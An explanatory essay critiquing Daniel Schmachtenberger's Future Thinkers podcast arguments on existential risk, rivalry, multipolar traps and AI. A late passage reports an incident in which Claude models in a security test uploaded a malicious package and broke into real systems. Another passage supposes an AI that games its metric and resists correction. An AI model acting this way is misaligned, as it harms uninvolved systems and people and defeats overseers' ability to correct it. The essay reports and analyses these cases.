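# Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Future Thinkers podcast: existential risk, AI and coordination

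## The episodes, the guest and the hosts

*Future Thinkers* is a podcast about technology, society and consciousness that Euvie Ivanova and Mike Gilliland started at the end of 2013. Between February 2017 and July 2018 they released seven episodes with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who co-founded the supplement company Neurohacker Collective and also speaks and writes about the survival of civilization. Two of the episodes are about improving brain function, and the other five are about threats to humanity. In those five, Schmachtenberger argues that dangers as different as nuclear war, ecological collapse and runaway AI share a few causes, and that people can remove those causes only by finding new ways to make decisions together.

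### The hosts and their guest

The show began without guests. The hosts recall on the Future Thinkers website that they kept falling into "deep, weird, philosophical conversations about the future" and decided in December 2013 to record them. Gilliland had studied audio and video production in Vancouver and worked in multimedia and online business. Ivanova, who grew up in a small Russian town and moved to Canada as a teenager, had studied psychology and worked in media and online marketing. They lived as digital nomads from 2012 to 2020.

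Neither host was a specialist in AI or risk, but they were familiar with the subjects. Gilliland and Ivanova interviewed Phil Torres about existential risks on *Future Thinkers* in March 2016, according to the directory podm8. Their other early guests included Robin Hanson, on brain emulation, and Vitalik Buterin, on the blockchain platform Ethereum.

In the introduction to Future Thinkers' *Solving The Generator Functions of Existential Risks*, available on Schmachtenberger's website, the hosts present him as co-founder of Neurohacker Collective and founder of the Emergence Project. A fuller biography accompanies another podcast interview, *Overcoming existential risks by redesigning civilization*. It lists him as Neurohacker's director of research and development, with an interest in personalized medicine and complex illness. It also describes a home-schooled childhood with early exposure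 to the designer Buckminster Fuller and to writers on complex systems such as Fritjof Capra and Stuart Kauffman. Their influence shows when he describes economies and governments in terms of organisms and ecosystems, and he credits Fuller for one of his main images. He later became a founding member of The Consilience Project, and HomeGrown Humans' *Existential risk* presents him in that role.

### Seven episodes, four conversations

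| Episode | Title in the show's list | Release |
|---|---|---|
| FTP036 | Global Phase Shift | 10 or 11 February 2017 |
| FTP042, FTP043 | Neurohacking; Neurohacking & Neurogenesis | between March and October 2017 |
| FTP046 | Winning Humanity's Existential Game | 16 October 2017 |
| FTP057, FTP058, FTP059 | Solving The Generator Functions of Existential Risks | by 25 July 2018 |

The show's own feed gives a firm date only for FTP046, which Future Thinkers (2017) posted on 16 October. The podm8 directory dates FTP036 to 10 February 2017, but it dates the previous episode to 19 January, a day earlier than the feed entry from Future Thinkers (2017). The hosts posted both episodes shortly before one in the morning, so the directory's times are probably some hours behind the feed's, which would put FTP036 on 11 February in the feed's time.

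Dating the 2018 series takes more inference. *Neurohacking an emergent system* (2018), a blog post of 25 July, recommends all three parts, so they were out by then. In the first part, Schmachtenberger says the public had learned a lot about Facebook since his last visit, and he mentions Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy whose use of Facebook data became a scandal in March 2018. He was probably speaking in the spring or early summer of that year. The posting times in the feed are one minute apart, which suggests that the hosts posted the whole conversation in one sitting.

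Schmachtenberger does not appear again in the podcast's published episode list, which runs to FTP136, but the hosts still put the 2018 series first among the "Top Episodes" in Future Thinkers' *What We're Up To*. The last of these conversations took place more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nothing he says in them about AI responds to language models like today's.

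In the transcript of FTP036, Future Thinkers' *Phase Shifting Humanity*, Ivanova asks for an optimistic vision of the future. Schmachtenberger answers that humanity is close to a "phase shift", a change in the foundations of its economy, government and infrastructure. He argues that an economy that must grow every year, and that turns raw materials into waste, cannot continue on a finite planet. He calls such a system self-terminating because its normal operation brings about its end. He then uses Fuller's image of humanity as a chick that has nearly finished the egg white and must hatch. He adds that an observer who knew nothing of birth would take a baby in the eighth month of pregnancy for a dangerous parasite.

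The comparison with birth is vivid, but it assumes a happy ending. A baby is born on schedule because countless earlier births shaped the process, whereas civilization has no earlier shifts of this kind to draw on. Schmachtenberger makes a related point when he notes that parasites often grow milder over generations because the deadliest strains die with their hosts. Humanity, he says, has no spare planets on which to learn the same lesson. The shift would therefore have to be deliberate, and we cannot infer from the analogy whether it will happen.

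Quotations from these conversations rely on the show's transcripts, which appear to have been produced by speech-recognition software. The transcripts have "chrono mass injections" for coronal mass ejections, which are eruptions of charged matter from the sun. The summary in P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Designing Post-Capitalist Systems To Manage Existential Risk* has the correct term. "Self-determinating" should be "self-terminating", and "level risk games" is almost certainly "rivalrous games". Schmachtenberger also makes some errors himself. In FTP036 he says that world population stayed under half a billion until the Industrial Revolution, but the usual estimates for 1750 are between 700 and 800 million. Population did rise steeply, as he says, but his figures need checking individually.

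### Three terms

In the Future Thinkers transcript of FTP046, Schmachtenberger opens by defining an existential risk as "some risk that could stop us from existing", meaning an event that threatens the whole species. A catastrophic risk would be dreadful but leave survivors. He illustrates the difference with two versions of World War III, one that nobody survives and one that some people in remote places do.

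This definition is narrower than the one the hosts used for their 2016 episode with Torres, which also included "irreversible damage to the human civilization." Schmachtenberger himself loosens the distinction almost immediately, saying that he wants to prevent both kinds of event. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that much of his evidence, such as the collapse of Syria, concerns disasters far short of extinction. It is easier to show that societies often ruin themselves than that the species will die out.

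Schmachtenberger defines exponential technology as "exponentially increased power to affect stuff". His examples are AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size, so it doubles at regular intervals, and ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold. In 2018 he explains that technology grows this way because it helps people build better technology, which helps them build still better technology. He warns that if the power to affect the world compounds and the quality of human choices does not, civilization destroys itself "no matter what".

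Engineers can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has a scale for power over the world in general, let alone for good choices, so "exponential" in that comparison describes a direction, not a measured rate. He also says in FTP036 that exponential growth in living things never lasts, and that it sometimes levels off and sometimes drops sharply. Showing that technology compounds today would not establish which will happen next.

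The last term is the win-lose game, which he also calls rivalrous. In Future Thinkers' transcript of the 2018 conversation, an ingroup competes against an outgroup for "some definition of a win". The sides may be two people, companies or countries. Each measures success by a few narrow standards, and anything outside them becomes an externality, a cost that falls on people or nature with no part in the decision. For instance, two fishing fleets competing for the largest catch have no reason to consider how many fish remain.

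The nearest term in game theory to Schmachtenberger's win-lose game is the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss, but his category is wider. He describes competition under capitalism as usually zero-sum and sometimes slightly positive-sum, "but still fundamentally win lose". Most economists would disagree, since two bakeries on one street take customers from each other and the neighbourhood gets better bread. The breadth of the term matters because he later claims that rivalrous games necessarily cause harm. That is close to a truism if a win-lose game is one in which each side tries to hurt the other, but it is a large empirical claim that needs evidence if the term also covers the bakeries.

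### How he sorted the risks in 2017

Gilliland's first question in FTP046 was which existential risks are the biggest. Schmachtenberger sorted the risks instead of ranking them, and began by separating natural events from those that people cause.

Natural dangers from space include asteroids and solar storms. Schmachtenberger thinks few natural dangers that arise on Earth could end the species, except very large volcanic eruptions. He is fairly hopeful about natural dangers overall because better information would let people avoid or soften many of them. For example, astronomers might find an asteroid early enough for someone to move it. His most detailed case is a repeat of the Carrington event, the great solar storm of 1859. He worries more about its effect on electronics than its direct effect on living things. A storm that burned out the cooling systems of nuclear power stations could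 turn them into what he calls "nuclear volcanos". Operators could protect that equipment in advance.

The example also shows that the categories in his first division overlap. The sun causes the storm, but people built the reactors that would make it so deadly.

Among human-caused risks, Schmachtenberger starts with damage to the biosphere, including climate change, ocean acidification and the loss of species. This damage is dangerous even if the planet stays habitable, because a partial failure can set off others. In Syria, he says, drought drove subsistence farmers into cities that could not support them, and the pressure on resources was one of many factors in the conflict. He then turns to war between great powers. He expects the United States to lose its clear supremacy as China rises, and says such transfers of power rarely went smoothly even before nuclear weapons.

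Exponential technologies come last, and here he makes his second division, between deliberate and accidental harm. The atomic bomb was once so hard to build that only large states could have one, and those states could watch and deter each other. As powerful technology gets cheaper and spreads to smaller groups, deterrence becomes less effective. In the accidental case, people build something self-sustaining that adapts faster than living things can and turns out to be incompatible with them.

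Much of Schmachtenberger's own list fits neither heading. Ocean acidification, for example, is a known side effect of burning coal that each polluter has reason to ignore. Nobody intends it, but after decades of warnings it is hard to call it an accident. Schmachtenberger offers no separate category for this kind of harm, though it interests him most, and within minutes he stops sorting risks and looks for a common cause behind all the categories.

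### Where AI comes in

AI is one subject among many in these conversations. In the 2017 survey, Schmachtenberger presents it mainly as a source of accidents. He refers listeners to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines how a machine far more capable than people could escape their control, but does not go through its arguments. He mentions the book alongside "grey goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's scenario of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. A little later, he lists artificial general intelligence among the dangers that society cannot rank because it has no reliable way to tell how serious they are.

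He mentions weapons just as briefly in 2018, when he describes armed drones as descendants of catapults and cannons. In FTP036, he expects automation to take over the jobs that nobody wants, so that neither the state nor the threat of poverty has to force people into them. He regards a basic income as a first step toward that economy.

His fullest example is Facebook, which sells advertising and so earns more when people stay longer. It uses AI and split testing (showing users different versions of a page and keeping whichever works best) to learn what holds each person's attention. For one user, that may be pictures of friends enjoying themselves without her, which make her feel worse but keep her looking. No one at the company has to intend this harm, because the system only has to do well by the measure its owners chose.

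Unlike Bostrom's scenario, this was already happening when Schmachtenberger described it, and it did not require a superintelligent machine. In describing the consequences, he says that depression, eating disorders and the likelihood of suicide rose along with such platforms, which shows at most that the trends coincided.

### The Qualia sponsorship

Neurohacker Collective sells a supplement called Qualia, which the hosts advertised. In the 2017 Future Thinkers feed, the notes to FTP042 and FTP043 include a code, FUTURE, for ten per cent off. Future Thinkers also credited Qualia as the sponsor of all three parts of the series on existential risk. Ivanova and Gilliland therefore had a commercial relationship with their guest's company when they published his longest statement of his views. They also interviewed his colleague Jordan Greenhall in the episode after FTP046, and the notes again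 linked to Qualia.

That is a reason to expect friendly interviewers, but it is poor evidence that the company bought him a platform. The blockchain project Aeternity sponsored his first appearance, and another blockchain firm sponsored FTP046. By late 2018 Qualia was sponsoring episodes that had nothing to do with him, including Future Thinkers' *The Witch & The Queen* (2018), a discussion of Jungian archetypes. His argument about existential risk also does not depend on supplement sales.

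The neurohacking episodes deserve more suspicion. In the Future Thinkers transcript of FTP042, Schmachtenberger defines neurohacking as using any tool or process to improve psychological or neurological function, from meditation to electrical brain stimulation. He recommends considering vitamins, herbs and "smart drugs" for cognition, among other tools. In FTP043, which Future Thinkers transcribed as a continuation of the same talk, he says that certain nutrients and mushrooms promote the growth of new neurons. His own company sold products of this kind, and the audience had a discount code.

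## The claim that most existential risks share a few causes

By 2018 Schmachtenberger had reduced his list of dangers to two "generator functions", his term for underlying causes that each produce many risks. One is rivalry multiplied by exponential technology. The other is the human habit of building systems that use up resources and leave waste. Future Thinkers traced all human-induced existential risks to these two causes in its show notes for the series. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions have other causes, so the claim covers most existential risks but not all.

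### Rivalry multiplied by technology

The argument about rivalry runs through the first of the 2018 episodes, with many digressions. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Win-lose games cause harm.
2. Technology multiplies the harm.
3. The planet can absorb only so much.
4. Nobody can withdraw the technology.
5. So rivalry must end, or civilization will.

Schmachtenberger supports the first premise mainly with history. Rivals hurt each other directly, as in war, and hurt everyone indirectly when they strip shared resources, pollute, or spread false information to protect an advantage. No one could opt out of this rivalry. In the 2017 episode, he describes peaceful tribes living side by side until one discovers that it can kill its neighbours and take their riverfront. From then on, the others must arm or "lose by default". Small tribes band together against large ones,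 and over time these alliances grow into kingdoms, nation states and trading blocs.

Schmachtenberger passes over a more hopeful side of the same history. Each time groups merged, the former rivals mostly stopped raiding each other, and millions of strangers now live under common laws. Rivalry can therefore shrink in one place while it grows in another, which a count of wars alone would not show.

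He illustrates the next two premises with predators. Lions get better at hunting about as slowly as gazelles get better at running, so neither wipes out the other. People, however, have drift nets, and a great white shark with a mile-long one would empty the sea and then starve. He adds that earlier civilizations also ruined themselves, but only locally, whereas a global supply chain could spread a collapse everywhere. One of his examples, the Byzantine Empire, is a poor one because the Ottomans conquered it.

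He defends the premise about withdrawal by pointing out that rivals copy any advantage once someone uses it. Nuclear weapons, for example, spread from one country to several. He also thinks states would cheat on a ban, which is an example of what he calls a multipolar trap.

### What the growth argument leaves out

To illustrate the logic with invented numbers, which are not Schmachtenberger's, suppose that people do 1 unit of harm a year today, that the planet can tolerate 100 units a year, and that harm grows continuously at 10 per cent a year. After *t* years, annual harm is e^(0.1*t*), which reaches 100 when *t* is ln(100) ÷ 0.1, or about 46 years.

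| Assumption | Harm after *t* years | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| Harm grows 10% a year | e^(0.1*t*) | in about 46 years |
| The same, but harm starts at half the level | 0.5 × e^(0.1*t*) | in about 53 years |
| Power grows 10% a year; harm per unit of power falls 5% a year | e^(0.05*t*) | in about 92 years |
| Power grows 10% a year; harm per unit of power falls 10% a year | 1 | never |

The second row supports Schmachtenberger's argument. Even halving all the harm in the world would add only seven years. A single improvement cannot keep up with growth if that growth continues.

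But the last two rows separate power from harm, which he tends to treat as one quantity. If people learn to use power more safely as fast as they acquire it, total harm stays level and never reaches the limit. His conclusion therefore needs the further premise that harm per unit of power cannot fall as fast as power grows while rivalry lasts. He asserts something like this when he says more power "ends up being more harm", but he does not argue for it.

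There is evidence against the claim in at least some fields. Deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by about 90 per cent since the 1920s, and carmakers competed throughout. Regulation, better roads and better medicine caused much of the decline, and none of them required carmakers to stop competing.

Weapons are a harder case because their harm does not rise smoothly. The power to destroy cities has grown enormously since 1945, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, though that could change in a day. If the yearly chance of such an attack never shrinks, disaster becomes almost certain in the long run. This may be the best form of the argument for weapons, but it does not depend on exponential growth. It also applies equally to accidents in a world without rivals, so it does not single out rivalry as the cause.

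### Complicated and complex systems

Schmachtenberger calls the things people design "complicated" and the things that evolve "complex". Someone assembles a computer from outside, for a few purposes, and it cannot repair itself, whereas a forest organizes itself and grows back after a fire. He complains that his computer is bad for his eyes and posture because its makers were not trying to protect either. They also had no reason, he says, to consider the places where its metals were mined.

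Those neglected effects are open loops. He defines toxicity as depletion or accumulation that results from an open loop in a network diagram. In such a diagram, arrows trace each material from where people take it to where it ends up. If the arrows lead back to the start, the material neither runs out nor piles up. With coal they don't, so the seam empties and carbon dioxide collects in the air. He wants to solve all such problems as a class, because he sees overfishing, a case of depletion, and plastic in the ocean, a case of accumulation, as results of the same mistake.

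Schmachtenberger says the danger comes from growth, as people keep converting living systems that can recover from damage into designed systems that can't. He says trade adds to the fragility. Making his computer, for example, depended on six continents, and a failure on any of them could have stopped production. As the biosphere loses species, it also loses some of its ability to stabilize itself. He argues that a civilization that keeps expanding this way will "eventually collapse".

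Schmachtenberger thinks nature closes its loops, unlike people, because a living thing that harmed its surroundings could not have survived natural selection. The Great Oxidation Event counts against this view. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air as a waste product of cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes. The oxygen was poisonous to much of the life of the time, but the cyanobacteria flourished because selection favours organisms that reproduce well and much of the harm fell on others. The loop that people open by burning coal was not closed before either, since coal formed from plants that sank into swamps and never fully rotted.

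Life did adapt to oxygen, and animals and microbes now use up nearly all that plants produce, but the adjustment took hundreds of millions of years. Schmachtenberger could fairly reply that people do not have that long, and that a species whose waste transforms the atmosphere is exactly what he fears. His warning would stand, but he would have to give up the sharp contrast between evolved and designed systems. Industry differs largely in its speed, and the natural systems around us look balanced partly because the unbalanced ones disappeared. Designed systems can also have closed loops, as when American recyclers recover nearly all the lead from old car batteries.

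### One problem at a time: the ozone layer

Schmachtenberger concludes from these two causes that anyone who tries to solve ocean dead zones, plastic or species loss "as one offs" "will certainly fail" and will delay collapse by a year at most. The ozone layer is a good test of this claim, because governments treated it as a separate problem, without first redesigning civilization.

Ozone in the upper atmosphere shields life from ultraviolet light. Refrigerators and spray cans once released chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. This was an open loop on a planetary scale. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out such chemicals. Every country has since ratified it, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather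 agency, the WMO. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third, relative to their levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, the agency expects ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

The ozone hole's size still varies a lot from year to year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the smallest in recent decades, but the next one was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributed the change to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Without the fall in ozone-destroying chemicals since 2000, that hole could have been one to two million square miles larger.

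IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* estimates that the Montreal Protocol prevents two million cases of skin cancer each year. The treaty achieved this by addressing a single problem, while its signatories remained economic and military rivals. It also counts against the premise that nobody can withdraw a technology, since countries have phased out more than 99 per cent of the production and use of about a hundred ozone-depleting substances.

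Some details of the story do support Schmachtenberger. Industry replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so solving one problem made another worse. Governments then had to amend the treaty to reduce the substitutes, which WMO expects will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. The ozone layer also hasn't fully recovered, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that emissions from chemical feedstocks, together with space debris, could delay its recovery by up to a decade.

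Success on this scale is rare, too. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, González and Zaelke (2025) call the ozone layer the "first and only" planetary system that people have endangered and then put on the path to recovery. One success is enough to refute the claim that such efforts must fail, though someone might believe it because there have been no others. CFCs were also an unusually easy target because relatively few companies made them and workable substitutes existed.

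Schmachtenberger can also be read more mildly, as saying that a civilization that saves its ozone layer can still be destroyed by something else. That is true, but it does not make separate efforts futile. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten unrelated dangers each have a one-in-ten chance of ending civilization this century. The chance of surviving all ten is about 35 per cent. Removing one danger raises it only to about 39 per cent, but halving the risk from each of the ten raises it to about 60 per cent.

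### Timber, paperclips and Facebook

Schmachtenberger's main AI analogy came up by accident in the 2017 episode. He describes a tree that shelters birds and pollinators, holds the soil in place and produces oxygen. Someone cuts it down and sells the timber for $10,000. That price reflects only the tree's usefulness as lumber, and the owner can exchange the money for anything else at the same price. Ivanova remarks that reducing complex things to uniform money sounds like grey goo, Drexler's scenario of self-copying machines. "It is", Schmachtenberger replies, and brings up an article that compares capitalism to a paperclip maximizer.

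Schmachtenberger compares capital to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment he associates with Bostrom. In it, a company gives a self-improving AI the job of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI grows more capable, takes the resources people need, and finally uses the atoms in their bodies. Its one goal does not include human survival, so it can do this without hating anyone. Schmachtenberger thinks capital behaves similarly because people who have it use it to get more. In his version, the intelligence is spread across a whole economy, with human beings as its working parts. He credits his colleague Forrest Landry with the underlying model, in which people abstract value from its setting, extract it and accumulate it.

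The comparison works well for the tree, because a timber company that counts only revenue will cut down a forest for much the same reason that the imaginary AI makes paperclips. It works less well for a whole economy, where companies want conflicting things, owners eventually spend their money on something else, and a government can tax timber or protect the forest. Bostrom's machine is frightening because no one can restrain it the way a government can restrain a company.

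Schmachtenberger's more concrete example is Facebook. He says its feed makes users envious and also favours fights, because people evolved to pay attention to them. Posts that make opponents look stupid spread further, and users become more extreme in all directions. He compares the damage to the side effects of the oil business.

Rivalry may explain only part of this. Companies compete for attention, and one that calmed its feed might lose users to another. But a company with no competitors would also earn more from advertising if its users stayed longer. The paperclip maximizer is an even clearer case, since the story doesn't require a rival. In both examples, the harm begins with a measure of success that leaves out most of what matters.

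### An AI developer without rivals

In 2018 Schmachtenberger attributed disasters from AI, biological weapons and nanotechnology to rivalry, describing them as old human choices made with more power. But a year earlier he had described most of the AI risks in Bostrom's book as accidents, which raises a problem for the rivalry argument.

Suppose one institution builds the only advanced AI in the world, with no competitors, enemies or deadline. It tells the system to reduce the number of reported illnesses, and the system prevents reports because that is easier than preventing illness. If the system is also capable enough to resist correction, the mistake could become permanent, even without any rivalry.

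In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of a much milder failure, four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

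Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test how much this belief mattered, Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the record with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that they had coordinated with each other or had goals beyond the assignment, and it could not identify a single root cause in training.

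The damage was far from catastrophic, and a test that asks a model to attack a computer is a kind of contest. But the trouble came from narrow pursuit of an assigned goal, combined with a human error in the setup, and didn't require a competitor.

Schmachtenberger's best reply is that competition leaves less time for care. A developer that fears falling behind will test less, and this developer's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour so serious. Anthropic supports slowing frontier development so that safety research can keep up. The reply is plausible, and it makes rivalry an important aggravating factor. But with more time, the lone developer could still miss its mistake, so ending rivalry would reduce the danger without removing its source.

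His other generator function fits accidental AI catastrophe better. An AI with a badly chosen goal is a designed system that someone optimized for a few purposes, leaving out everything else. If he had classified it there, the imaginary developer would be an example of his theory instead of an exception to it.

### Other names for the cause

Schmachtenberger also describes the common cause in three other ways, and says his 2018 versions "end up mapping to the same thing".

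The earliest cause Schmachtenberger named, in 2017, is broken sense-making. People cannot set priorities if they do not know, for example, how long coral reefs have left, and competitors have reason to hide information and mislead each other. He says that about half the articles in leading medical journals turn out to be wrong or misinterpreted within five years, so readers might as well consult tea leaves. Even if the figure is right, the comparison is wrong because most untested treatments do not work, so a source that is right half the time is far better than guessing.

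In 2018 he adds a failure to cooperate at scale. He cites *Scale*, a book by the physicist Geoffrey West, for the idea that a group's ability follows an S-shaped curve as the group grows, rising quickly and then levelling off. Past the inflection point, where each newcomer begins to add less than the one before, he expects members to "defect", either by leaving or by serving themselves at the group's expense. But the curve implies that the temptation to leave comes later, because at the inflection point each newcomer still adds more than the average member contributes. The average is therefore still rising, and a smaller group would do worse per head. West's book also contains a counterexample, since cities tend to become more productive per person as they grow.

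The last version of the claim is that humanity has a theory of causation but no theory of choice. People can learn from science how to make a stone hammer, a gun or a nuclear bomb, but not what to do with them, so by default their use depends on money and competition. This version is overstated, because philosophers and economists have produced many theories of choice. Humanity lacks agreement about which goals are worth having.

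These are separate causes, because repairing one would not necessarily repair the others. Two countries may understand that an arms race endangers both and still continue it. A united and peaceful world could have released CFCs for decades before any chemist suspected a problem. People who are well informed and cooperate smoothly may not care about later generations. The failures do feed each other, though, since lies make cooperation harder and distrust encourages more lies.

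The looseness makes the thesis hard to refute. If a danger turns out not to involve rivalry, he can attribute it to poor sense-making or bad choices, which together cover almost anything people do wrong. He also sets no date beyond "the next not very long time", so continued survival never counts against him. A testable version would name one cause and make a definite prediction, such as that rival powers will never greatly reduce a global danger while they remain rivals. The ozone treaty has already refuted that prediction. A more modest one is that rivals succeed only when substitutes are cheap and few companies make the harmful product. Carbon dioxide meets neither condition, so it would be a fair test.

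## Multipolar traps and the race to build AI

Every country would benefit from a stable climate, but each saves money if it keeps burning coal while the others cut back. Schmachtenberger calls a situation like this a multipolar trap, which he defines in the 2018 Future Thinkers transcript as one where "the local optimum for an individual agent" leads to "the global minimum for the whole". When every party does what is best for itself, all of them end up worse off. He thinks rivalry, his first generator function, creates these traps, and he wants to get rid of them as a category instead of one at a time.

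Schmachtenberger's three examples of multipolar traps are tribes that have to arm, tribes that cut down a forest, and states that build AI weapons. The examples differ in whether the parties can see each other cheat and whether they get another chance afterwards, which largely determines how hard each trap is to escape.

### Where the idea comes from

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds cows until the grass is gone. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that the users accept and someone enforces.

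The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the term "multipolar trap" in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which borrows the god Moloch from an Allen Ginsberg poem as a symbol for such traps. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profit. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, and the others have the same reason to do so.

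In a race to the bottom, competitors abandon a standard one after another because any company that kept it while the others didn't would be at too great a disadvantage. Schmachtenberger described an example in 2023 on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification. A company that paid the full cost of recycling its materials and preventing pollution would have to charge far more than its competitors, so "either everybody has to or nobody can".

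### Tribes that have to arm

Schmachtenberger's story about tribes closely resembles *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), by the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler. Schmookler argued that if one of several peaceful tribes turns to conquest, its neighbours are destroyed, are absorbed, flee or imitate it. In all four cases, people who live by force end up with more of the land. Schmachtenberger doesn't name Schmookler or Alexander in the 2018 series, so he may have taken the idea from them or from someone else.

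In 2018 he adds that the win-lose game became "obligate". He says cultures that put their effort into the arts, education and healthcare gave people better lives, but wars decided which cultures survived. On The Great Simplification, he makes the same point with a thought experiment about the plough. Some peoples who revered the buffalo would not castrate an animal and whip it across a field all day. Their neighbours did, and they grew more food, raised more children and survived the bad years.

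This case is harsher than a quarrel over trees because a tribe that loses a war may never get a chance to retaliate. Even so, "obligate" is too strong. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and still exists, partly because it belongs to a regional defence pact that includes the United States. A weak country can sometimes rely on another country's weapons instead of building its own, though those weapons still exist.

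### Two tribes and a forest

In the forest case, each tribe would like to keep the trees. But each expects the other to cut them down and use the wood against it in war or trade, so both cut as fast as they can. Schmachtenberger calls this a "multi-polar prisoner's dilemma". He gives no figures, so the payoffs below are invented to make the logic easier to check. Tribe A's payoff comes first in each cell.

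| | B preserves | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A preserves** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B preserves, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by preserving. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by preserving. Cutting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. So both cut and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had preserved.

This reasoning assumes that the tribes meet only once. Suppose instead that they meet every season, and that each tribe preserves until the other cuts, then cuts for ever. Let *δ* be the weight a tribe puts on next season compared with this one. Preserving for ever is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, or 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings 4 now and 1 in every later season, which is worth 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Preserving is at least as good when *δ* is one third or more. A cheater gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later season, so only a very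 impatient tribe would cheat.

The result depends on the tribes noticing the cheating. If it stays hidden for *k* seasons, the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 1/3. A delay of two seasons raises the minimum *δ* from 0.33 to about 0.58, and a delay of ten raises it to about 0.90. The result also depends on there being later rounds, because retaliation doesn't threaten a tribe that can conquer its neighbour after one season of cutting. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two tribes that expect the worst of each other can still keep cutting for ever.

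Schmachtenberger's description suggests a game in which cooperation is easier. His tribes would all prefer to keep the forest, but they cut because they expect to lose it anyway. If so, a lone cutter should get less than 3, because it has lost something it valued. If that payoff is 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. A tribe that trusts its neighbour to preserve now does best by preserving too. If *p* is the chance that the neighbour preserves, preserving is worth 3*p* on average and cutting is worth 1 + *p*, so preserving is better whenever *p* is more than one half.

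This weakens his conclusion that rivalry must end. The tribes can keep competing over fishing grounds and trade as long as each has good reason to believe the other will leave the trees alone. He is still right that good intentions are not enough, because two tribes that both love the forest will destroy it if neither trusts the other to leave it alone.

### Weapons nobody wants

Schmachtenberger's third case is a world of armed drones that recognize faces. He says everyone would rather not live in that world, yet countries keep developing the technology. He argues that a treaty would not help, because each side expects the other to cheat in secret and to win the next world war if it "gets the tech first". States therefore either sign the treaty and cheat, or never sign it.

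Two assumptions make this problem harder than the forest example: that nobody can see the cheating, and that whoever cheats successfully wins for good. If both are true, repeated play does not protect against cheating. Whether they are true varies by weapon, and the history of shared resources and arms treaties gives some idea of how much.

### What happened to real commons and real treaties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of communities that had managed shared resources for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared pasture than he could feed over the winter. The villagers had found an answer to Hardin's problem 450 years before he described it. In the Japanese village of Hirano, guards patrolled the common land and demanded cash and sake from anyone they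 caught breaking the rules. People in both villages still had their own animals and their own interests, but they also had clear limits and neighbours who would notice cheating.

Ostrom's cases refute the idea that tribes sharing a forest must destroy it. They are weaker evidence about countries, because nobody can fine a nuclear power as easily as a village can fine a cow owner. Schmachtenberger also accepts that small groups can keep agreements, so he mainly doubts that large ones can.

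Nuclear weapons are a test case for those doubts. In the 2017 episode on Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger asks why countries kept building until they had "hundreds of times" the weapons needed to kill all life on Earth. That figure is not credible. Research on nuclear winter suggests that a large war could starve billions of people, which is still far from ending all life. The world's stockpile had also fallen by then, from roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 15,000, and it is now around 12,000. He attributes the build-up to arms companies profiting from it. That may be partly true, but it is a different cause from a multipolar trap, because a country could overbuild to please its contractors even if it trusted its rivals.

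The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, and inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles. The two countries were still rivals, so this is good evidence that verification can partly replace trust. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most arms reductions came after the Cold War had ended and the rivalry had eased. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China is adding warheads.

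The Biological Weapons Convention is much better evidence for Schmachtenberger's argument. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it in 1972, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme under civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, so the deception could last for years.

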